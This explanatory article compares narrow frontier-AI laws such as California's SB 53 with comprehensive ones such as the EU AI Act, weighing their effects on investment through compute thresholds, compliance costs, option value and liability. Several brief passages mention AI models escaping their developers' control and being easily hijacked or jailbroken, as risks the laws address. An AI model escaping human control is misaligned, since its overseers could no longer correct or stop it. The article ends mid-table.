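# Narrow and comprehensive AI laws: the argument over investment

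## What is a narrow AI bill, and how does it differ from a comprehensive one?

A narrow AI bill is a proposed law that places duties only on the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models, usually to guard against severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. "Narrow" describes the bill rather than the AI, since the models it covers are general-purpose ones that write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. A comprehensive AI law covers many kinds of AI system and harm, and it binds both the makers of AI and the organisations that use it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a narrow law. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known comprehensive one.

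A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or an employer, that uses an AI system in its own work. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks American state legislation, wrote that SB 53's focus on developers set it apart from bills aimed at deployers.

### Drawing a line around the frontier

In ordinary usage a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A statute needs a firmer definition, because a company has to know whether the law will apply before it spends money on training, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Legislators have mostly settled on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice as practical, because a developer can estimate the figure in advance and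 calculate it cheaply, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. The paper also warns that compute is a crude proxy for danger, and argues that regulators should use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny but generally not to decide what safeguards those models need.

SB 53 sets its line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The usual estimate of a model's training compute is

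6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word-pieces that the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model produces its prediction. The training program then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters, and this backward pass, as *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) notes, costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two operations and four more make six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

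6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

which is almost exactly California's line. For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. The run would occupy roughly 10,000 of these chips for a year, and more in practice, since real training does not reach the rated speed.

Most models use far less compute than this. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, lists a model called Trinity Large that also trained on 17 trillion tokens but used an estimated 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about a seventy-fifth of the Californian figure. The estimate counts only the 13 billion parameters that are active for any one token, out of the model's 400 billion.

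The estimate is rough, which matters for models near the threshold. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which uses the same formula to calculate the emissions from training, reports that the multiplier is typically between 5 and 8. With those values, the estimate for the trillion-parameter example ranges from 8.5 × 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^26, so the same model could fall above or below the threshold. The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Heim and Koessler had advised leaving these out, partly because in 2024 they usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run.

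A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary broadly in favour of SB 53, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed the law would take half as many by January 2027. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter under that post pointed out that the largest Claude models could still exceed the threshold,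 since Kaplan wrote only "most". Still, a model can already be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and fall outside SB 53's definition, in which case the law requires no release report for it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

Many narrow laws add a revenue threshold to spare small companies. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both this threshold and a computing threshold of 10^26 operations used to train a model. A smaller company that exceeded only the computing threshold would still have to publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious incidents, but only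 large developers face the law's civil penalties. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of revenue. According to the Reason Foundation, it would apply to a developer that had spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least one model had cost $5 million or more.

### Who, which harms, and how heavy

People who call a law narrow or broad may be referring to the range of organisations it binds, the range of harms it addresses or, more loosely, how much it demands. These vary separately, and treating them as one thing causes a lot of confusion in the argument over investment.

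One difference is the range of organisations a law covers. SB 53 applies only to developers. Its predecessor SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The EU's Act covers much more of the supply chain, with separate roles for providers (those who put AI on the market), deployers, importers and distributors. It also sets a lower compute threshold, 10^25 operations, for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and regulators can apply those rules to smaller models too.

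SB 53 covers a narrow set of harms, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition however many people were harmed in total. CSIS describes the EU regime as also covering violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm.

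Laws with similarly narrow scope can differ in how much they require of companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to the company. No official approves a model before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and negligible for the biggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. SB 1047 targeted much the same class of model but was far more demanding. It included a provision for shutting a model down completely, which CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial. Illinois's SB 315 falls somewhere between the two because it requires evaluation by outside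 experts.

A broad law can also be light, as part of the EU AI Act shows. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the Act's tiers. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places most of its obligations on "high-risk" uses. The main duty for an ordinary chatbot is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and the Act does not regulate systems that pose little or no risk. A law that contained only the chatbot rule would bind an enormous number of businesses and cost each of them very little.

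### No AI statute at all

Governments can also leave existing regulators to apply existing rules instead of writing an AI-specific law, as Britain does. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records that the Labour Party pledged in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but that the government has not introduced such legislation. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. British companies that use AI are still subject to data-protection law, discrimination law and their industry's regulator.

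### One loan tool under each system

Suppose a frontier developer has $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up with 20 employees builds a tool on that model to score loan applicants, and a bank buys the tool.

Under a narrow law like SB 53, nearly all the duties fall on the developer. It must publish its safety framework and review it every year, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The start-up has no duties under the law. Even if it fine-tunes the model, it does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used. The bank may well have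 more revenue than the developer, but its revenue is irrelevant because it has trained nothing. The bank is instead bound by older law, such as the federal rules against discrimination in lending, which also require it to give reasons when it turns an applicant down.

A comprehensive law like the EU's covers the developer, the start-up and the bank. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The start-up's position changes most, because the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the 20-person firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It needs a risk-management system, a quality-management system, controls on its data, technical documentation, provision for human oversight and a plan for monitoring the tool after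 sale. The bank, as deployer, must follow the start-up's instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system on them.

In a country with no AI statute, such as Britain, the developer can choose whether to offer its model for government testing. The start-up has to handle personal data lawfully and satisfy its customer. The bank is accountable to its financial regulator and under discrimination law for the loans it makes, whether a clerk or a program scored the applications, and will probably use its contract to pass some of that responsibility to the start-up.

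For the start-up and the bank, then, a narrow law is nearly the same as no AI law. Any direct cost falls on the developer, which may try to pass some of it on through higher prices.

### What counts as AI investment

The phrase "AI investment" covers at least four kinds of decision, and a law need not push them all in the same direction.

Spending on model development pays for researchers and training runs. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so it can spread the cost of one jurisdiction's paperwork over worldwide sales. Data centre builders look for electricity, land and planning permission, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not obviously make a site better or worse. SB 1047 would have been an exception, because its obligations on suppliers of computing power would have applied to data centre operators.

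Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of them, is more exposed to a comprehensive statute than to a narrow one. A backer of the loan-scoring start-up has to estimate how much of a 20-person payroll will go on compliance, and judge whether banks will buy the tool at all if using it gives them legal duties of their own.

The fourth decision is whether to offer a product in a country. This can be the most direct response to a law, but it may not show up in investment statistics, because it involves no construction and a company can reverse it in weeks. The EU's Act applies to providers who put AI on the European market wherever they are based, as Chun and colleagues note, so a company that moved its laboratory from Paris to London would still be covered if it went on selling in France. It could avoid the Act by withholding the product from the European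 market. Evidence about one of these decisions is therefore weak evidence about the others. A run of data-centre announcements, for instance, is little help in judging whether start-ups can raise money.

### Opposition from two sides

Some opponents of narrow bills say that they will drive investment away. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics of the bill argue its requirements could burden developers unduly and inhibit innovation. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that set a threshold of 10^25 operations, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Other opponents say that narrow bills leave out most of the harm, such as that from a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from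 ethnic minorities, and that only a comprehensive statute would be enough.

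## How could a law aimed at a few companies deter investment?

People who expect a narrow law to drive investment away need to explain how duties on a handful of developers would change investors' decisions. Opponents offer several explanations, and some can be right even if others are wrong. For example, a law could require very little paperwork from those developers and still lead one of them not to launch a product in the country.

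### The cost of compliance

A covered developer has to hire staff, pay evaluators and keep records. These costs reduce the return on building models, so a project that would have been barely profitable no longer is. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which most of SB 53's duties begin, would spend 4% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre, similarly argues that compliance costs act as barriers to entry for smaller firms. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 partly by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. At the old threshold, the same $20 million would have been 20% of revenue.

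Existing estimates are far below $20 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding version of the EU's rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It allowed for five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality-management system. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the investment in it, and about €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 0.07%. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so a low figure suited its case, but a critic's estimate is also low. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE bill, another narrow proposal. The answers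 ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year answer comes to $562,000. Asking chatbots is a weak method, and Rinehart takes the wide range of answers as a sign that nobody can predict the cost.

Neither estimate includes delay, which could cost far more. The Future Society's extra internal evaluation of a 10^26 model lasts more than five months. If the developer had to wait for it to finish before selling a model that would earn $100 million a month, the delay would cost over $500 million. The total cost therefore depends much more on whether evaluation delays the release than on what the evaluators earn. Skilled people may also be scarcer than money. Wooster (2026), in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, complains that Meta devoted 590,000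 engineering hours to regulatory work, roughly a year's work for 295 people. That is a serious diversion, but the figure is for foreign digital regulation, not a short law about frontier models.

The best reply to the cost argument is that only work a company wasn't already doing should count as a cost of the law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE bill, said that it largely replicates what big developers had already promised to do voluntarily (IAPP, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). A fixed annual cost also has little effect on a company that has already decided to pay it, because another training run doesn't increase it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per frontier model by late 2027, and $20 million would be between 0.7% and 2% of that. Some of the spending may be investment that staff already wanted. *What We Know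 about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that employees who work on AI safety and ethics often cite existing or expected regulation to win budgets from their managers.

The argument that compliance costs deter investment is weak for the largest developers, but reasonable for a company just above the law's threshold if compliance really costs tens of millions.

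### Waiting for the rules

A company may delay investing before any law exists because it does not know what the law will require. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) gives the standard explanation. It applies when a firm cannot recover the money it spends and can postpone the decision, two conditions that Pindyck had set out earlier in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building at once is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting, and a firm that ignores it invests too soon.

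An undecided AI law can have the same effect as the undecided price. Suppose that a project costs 100 and will return 130 if the rules turn out mild or 90 if they turn out strict, at even odds. The returns are valued at the moment of investment. Investing now is worth

0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 90 − 100 = 10

If the firm waits a year, it will see the rules and invest only if they are mild. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth

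0.5 × (130 − 100) / 1.1 = 13.6

The firm waits, and half the time it never invests. Now suppose the legislature passes a law that fixes the return at 110, the average of the two earlier possibilities. Investing at once is still worth 10, but waiting is now worth only 10 / 1.1 = 9.1 because the firm would learn nothing from it, so the firm invests immediately.

The table varies the law while keeping the cost at 100.

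| Rules | Invest now | Wait a year | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: 130 or 90, even odds | 10 | 13.6 | Waits |
| Settled at 110 | 10 | 9.1 | Invests now |
| Settled at 102 | 2 | 1.8 | Invests now |
| Settled at 90 | −10 | 0 | Never invests |
| 110 now, with a one-in-four chance of 90 next year | 5 | 6.8 | Waits |

Even a fairly strict law, one that cuts the return from an average of 110 to 102, can bring the investment forward. It would still leave the firm's owners worse off, because the opportunity was worth 13.6 to them while the rules were unsettled and is worth 2 under that law. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby against a law that would lead it to invest sooner, and its opposition is poor evidence of what it would do once the law passed.

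Prolonged indecision can therefore deter investment just as a law can. A government that promises a bill year after year without publishing one keeps investors in the situation described in the table's first row. A firm decision not to legislate would also end that situation, provided investors believed the decision would last.

Studies of other kinds of policy fit the theory. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty from newspaper coverage and found that higher uncertainty was associated with lower investment and employment in industries that depend heavily on policy. The 2015 working paper lists defence, healthcare and infrastructure construction among these industries, and reports that jumps in uncertainty came before falls in investment across 12 major economies. This does not prove that uncertainty caused the falls, since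 a looming recession could produce both. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* reports effects on firms' investment and research spending, particularly at the firms most exposed to climate-related risks. For technology, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, conclude that uncertainty discourages investment more consistently than regulation itself does, especially at smaller firms. There is less evidence specific to AI law. *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) links jumps in a newspaper index to lower share prices, hours worked and wages, but the index tracks uncertainty about AI in general.

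Legal certainty does not help investment when the certain outcome is bad. In the table, a law that settles the return at 90 ends the project, which had an even chance of going ahead a year later while the law was undecided. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may be a real example. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) link the GDPR's introduction to a relative fall in some American venture investment in Europe. Even in that case, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suspect that uncertainty about how to comply partly explains how firms responded.

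Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly, rather than wait, to get in ahead of competitors. If a year's delay let rivals in and cut the project's return under mild rules from 130 to 120, waiting would be worth only 9.1, and the firm would invest at once, with the rules still undecided. Frontier developers are probably close to this position because they compete over months, unlike a bank planning a system that it will use for ten years. Some AI spending is also easier to recover than the rest. The money spent on training a model is sunk, but the developer can sell the model in other countries, and a data centre can serve customers abroad if one country's rules turn out badly.

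### A first law as a sign of more to come

The table's last row is the most awkward for supporters of a narrow bill. A critic can accept that SB 53 costs developers little and still see it as a sign that the legislature is willing to regulate and will pass stricter laws later. Investors who agree will give little weight to how mild today's rules are. In the worked example, the project returns 110, but a stricter law next year might cut that to 90. The firm prefers to wait once the chance of such a law exceeds one in twelve. The threshold is this low because the project has a thin margin and waiting costs the firm only a year's interest. With a more profitable project, the firm would tolerate a higher chance of a stricter law before choosing to wait.

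Narrow laws have some built-in ways for their scope to change. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the yearly recommendations under SB 53 cover the definitions of both a frontier model and a large frontier developer. A fixed compute threshold can also cover more models over time without amendment. A legal briefing on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection counts models rather than companies, and the revenue threshold would still apply. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models also suggests that more efficient training can keep models below the compute threshold.

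The argument depends on evidence that passing a mild law makes a strict one *more* likely, but so far the rules have mostly become lighter. SB 53 is much less demanding than SB 1047, and its drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits during drafting. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act after passing it, and penalties are now capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A mild law might also satisfy voters who would otherwise demand a harsher one. Nor does having no law prevent a strict one from arriving suddenly, since a legislature that writes its first AI law in the month after a disaster is unlikely to write a mild one. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, suggest that a large disaster might be the biggest threat to the AI industry, and compare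 it with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power.

### Liability for rare disasters

Some proposals would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause, so investors would have to price in an event that may never happen but could be ruinous. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to $50 billion of damage, the expected cost is $50 million a year for a company able to pay in full. A company worth $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $5 million a year. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in, shifts the rest of the loss to the victims or the public. The expected cost of the same law is therefore ten times as high for the richer company, whereas compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies.

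A company would normally insure against such a risk by paying a regular premium. But *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. An uninsured company has to hold more capital or accept the risk of ruin, and either can deter investors.

A new law can deter investment in this way only if it adds liability that courts would not have imposed anyway. A developer whose carelessness contributes to a disaster may already face negligence claims, and fines capped at $1 million per violation add almost nothing to a $50 billion lawsuit. The objection is stronger against a bill that holds developers liable without proof of fault, or that doesn't make clear what "reasonable" care means.

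Guerreiro and colleagues also ask whether making developers pay for harm is the right tool. In their economic model, developers are more optimistic about risk than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe what any developer really believes. A tax on harm fails to produce the right amount of testing because optimistic developers do not expect to pay it. Limited liability further weakens the effect of damages. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to require a trial on a limited number of users when uncertainty is high, then either approve wider release or order a withdrawal. This might not reassure investors any more than liability would, since a refusal after the trial would leave them with a model that nobody could buy. The analysis covers the release of an algorithm and does not estimate how many developers would still pay to build one.

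### Staying under the threshold, or moving

A company can avoid a threshold law by staying small. Suppose a developer has $490 million of revenue and earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If it crosses the threshold, it has to add $100 million of sales just to cover the assumed compliance bill of $20 million. It might put off an expansion for that reason, or trim a training run to finish just below 10^26 operations.

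Avoidance can do only limited damage, because no sensible company gives up more to avoid a duty than the duty would cost. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer will not sacrifice $200 million of profit to escape it. A developer whose sales are growing quickly will also pass within months through the range where avoidance is worthwhile. Avoidance is a serious worry only when the duties are expensive, for instance because they delay releases.

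Moving abroad is harder, and it does not help a company avoid a law like the EU's, which covers everyone who sells in the EU market. It also means persuading researchers to emigrate, which probably costs more than $20 million for a laboratory of any size. Threatening to leave, however, costs almost nothing. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how companies and countries act strategically while governments are still writing the rules, so a government has to consider that a threat to leave may be strategic. A law is more likely to affect where a company opens its next laboratory than to make it move an existing one, since a company choosing a city for a new office has little to lose by picking one with fewer rules.

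### Why market size matters

A developer can withhold a product from a country more easily than it can move, and whether it does so depends on the size of the country. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in profit from a small country and $2 billion from a large one, and each country passes a law that costs $20 million a year to obey. The developer would stop selling in the small country and comply in the large one.

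Applying this reasoning to Britain, Ritchie and colleagues write that its limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight", in which companies leave rather than meet requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. The EU's market is large enough for the opposite to happen. Companies that cannot afford to leave may adopt EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, which is known as the Brussels Effect. Ritchie and colleagues think a Brussels Effect in AI is more likely than a London one. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the possible loss of access to frontier models as a reason not to legislate, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*.

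Paperwork alone would probably not justify leaving a country of Britain's size. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue made an assumed 3% of it there, leaving would give up $1.5 billion in sales to save $20 million. A developer would need a stronger reason, such as a rule that delayed its launches or forced it to reveal how a model works. It might also worry about precedent, since a company that would tolerate one country's test could still fear 30 different tests in 30 countries. An article in ProMarket argues that separate national rules can work well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little, but frontier models have enormous economies of scale. The article also argues that companies may start to favour international harmonisation once the differences between national rules become too sharp. A small country can reduce the danger by requiring what developers already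 do, and Ritchie and colleagues recommend that Britain build on companies' existing safety commitments and the EU's requirements.

A small country also has more to lose from lacking access to an AI product than from lacking an AI laboratory. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of AI's economic value to come from its use, and they expect competition to pass much of that value to customers rather than developers. If a frontier model disappeared from the market, banks, hospitals and software firms across the country would have to use a worse one.

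In a large market, the risk is instead that developers will put new laboratories elsewhere and serve the market from outside. They will mostly keep selling in the large market, so its businesses will still have their tools. A badly designed rule also does more damage in a large market, because developers cannot escape it by leaving and may apply it everywhere.

### Start-ups that build on the models

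A narrow law could still raise the prices that the loan-scoring start-up described earlier pays its supplier. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue spread $20 million of compliance costs evenly over its sales, a start-up that spent $1 million a year on access to the model would pay $400 more. If the developer had only $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay $40,000 more. But the smaller developer could hardly raise its prices by 4% while a giant competitor raised its own by 0.04%. Competition would therefore protect the start-up, and the smaller developer's shareholders would have to absorb most of the cost.

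*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the relationship between a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. Suppose, for illustration, that each company receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and that its cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds half a unit. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

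If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.9, slightly less than the product would have reached without a law, the developer can stop paying for safety because the specialist must meet the standard regardless. The specialist adds the whole 0.9 and keeps 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, while the developer earns 0.9. The product ends up less safe than with no law, which is the backfiring in the title. If the regulator instead requires the developer to add at least 0.7, the specialist still adds its half unit and safety rises to 1.2. The developer's profit slips to 0.71, and the specialist's rises to 0.95.

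In this example, a law aimed only at the developer helps the start-up, which receives a safer model without paying for it. This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the revenue split is fixed. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rules, so the developer can recover some of its loss. The second is that customers will pay for safety. They may pay for a tool that makes fewer mistakes about loans, but few would pay extra because a model is worse at helping someone make a weapon, and for that kind of safety the duty is closer to a pure cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where unsafe AI costs the downstream firms money. There, the provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can then charge higher access fees. But the paper treats all the downstream firms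 as alike, so it cannot show whether a 20-person start-up fares worse than a bank.

A law aimed at large developers can also affect start-ups that use open weights. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a law makes the developer answerable for what strangers do with them, the safest choice is not to publish. Start-ups that had been using the weights for free must then pay for access to a closed model or settle for an older one. The law's treatment of openness therefore matters more to these start-ups than the paperwork it requires of developers. The EU's Act gives open-source models some exemptions. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find that the definition of "open" and the size of the penalty both affect whether a developer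 releases its model and how much work specialists then put into adapting it. New York's drafters addressed part of the problem. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE bill did not make companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model.

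## Why do some critics want a comprehensive law instead?

If the loan-scoring tool wrongly turns someone down, a law like SB 53 does not help that person. The frontier developer may have published its safety framework on time and assessed every catastrophic risk correctly, but the applicant still may not know that a program made the decision and gains no new way to challenge it. Critics who want a comprehensive law usually begin with cases like this. They can accept that a frontier model could cause a disaster and still object that ordinary AI systems already deny people jobs and loans and invade their privacy, and that the banks, employers and police forces using those systems have never trained a large model.

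Britain's planned frontier AI bill drew criticism for its narrow scope before anyone had seen a draft. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that they expected the bill to be "so narrow" that it would not help manage the effects of recent systems such as ChatGPT. The government had said the bill would target "tomorrow's models, not today's".

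### The human rights committee's case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The report draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. Its examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately harms Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. None of these would meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

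The committee found that British law mostly takes effect when an organisation puts an AI system to use. Before then, no regulator can test the system or block its release, and the AI Security Institute has no statutory power to insist on seeing a model. Once the system is in use, several regulators each handle some of the harms, but no body coordinates them. People often do not know that AI has affected them, which makes it hard to complain. The committee also objects that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often weaker and less able to spot a fault.

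The loan tool shows why the committee wants duties along the whole supply chain. The bank can check whether the tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than another, but it probably cannot find out why. The start-up can change how the tool weighs an applicant's history, but only the frontier developer knows what text went into the underlying model. If the law holds the bank alone responsible, the company best placed to fix the fault may have little reason to do so. The model by Laufer and colleagues gives some support for this, because putting duties only on the specialist can backfire in it. But putting duties only on the developer worked well, so the model supports including developers more than it supports including everyone.

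The committee proposes a dedicated AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced the committee's report, describes a single independent oversight body that would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Companies would have to carry out due diligence suited to their place in the supply chain and tell people when a system that significantly affects them uses AI. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

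Some of the proposals are much tougher on frontier developers than SB 53 is. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes a recommendation to prohibit very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. An investor who disliked SB 53 would dislike this ban even more. A comprehensive law can therefore cover more companies than a narrow one and still be stricter on frontier developers.

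The report makes a good case that existing protection has gaps, but this does not mean that one AI statute is the best way to fill them. Parliament could amend lending or data-protection law to give rejected borrowers a right to reasons, whether the lender used a neural network or a paper form. A criminal offence of making sexualised deepfakes does not require a register of AI systems. The objection is weaker against the committee's proposal for testing before release, because general law on discrimination or privacy usually takes effect only once there is something to complain about.

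Copyright is a harder case for either kind of law. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency alleged that the developer had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped the claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A bill on catastrophic risk would not have helped Getty, and a comprehensive one would have helped only if Parliament had set conditions for selling a model in Britain regardless of where the developer had trained it.

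### Leading models below the line

Another criticism of narrow laws is that they may miss the models they are meant to cover. The best evidence is Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. If so, small changes to how California counts operations would not bring those models above that threshold.

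Some duties under SB 53 apply to the company and others to individual models. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic is covered if its largest models exceed that threshold, but it owes no release reports for models below it. A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under the law. The Carnegie Endowment gave the example of DeepSeek in October 2025, noting that its latest models fell below the threshold although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

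The gap is likely to widen. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer training methods give roughly three times as much capability for the same compute. On those guesses, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, and after a further small gain the law would no longer cover such a model. California's yearly review is meant to address this, but the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace.

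Kaplan's finding weakens the case for a narrow law that relies on one fixed compute threshold, but it does not favour a comprehensive law as such. The EU also uses a compute threshold, although its threshold is lower and regulators can add models, so it is less likely to miss one.

### Other ways to pick out the frontier

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Setting it at 10^25 would cover many of the models now left out, but it would also cover smaller companies as training got cheaper, which was David Sacks's objection to the draft federal bill.

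A legislature can instead use spending to decide which companies a law covers. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to a "very large frontier developer". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Spending is a better guide to ambition than compute, because a company that learns to train more efficiently usually spends the savings on more research. The test also covers well-funded new laboratories that have not yet sold anything, which SB 53's revenue threshold largely exempts.

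The table applies three tests to four invented developers.

| Developer | SB 53's full duties | Any model above 10^25 | SB 27's spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: revenue $10bn, research $4bn, largest model 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory: no revenue, research $2bn, largest model 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: revenue $30m, research $60m, largest model 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
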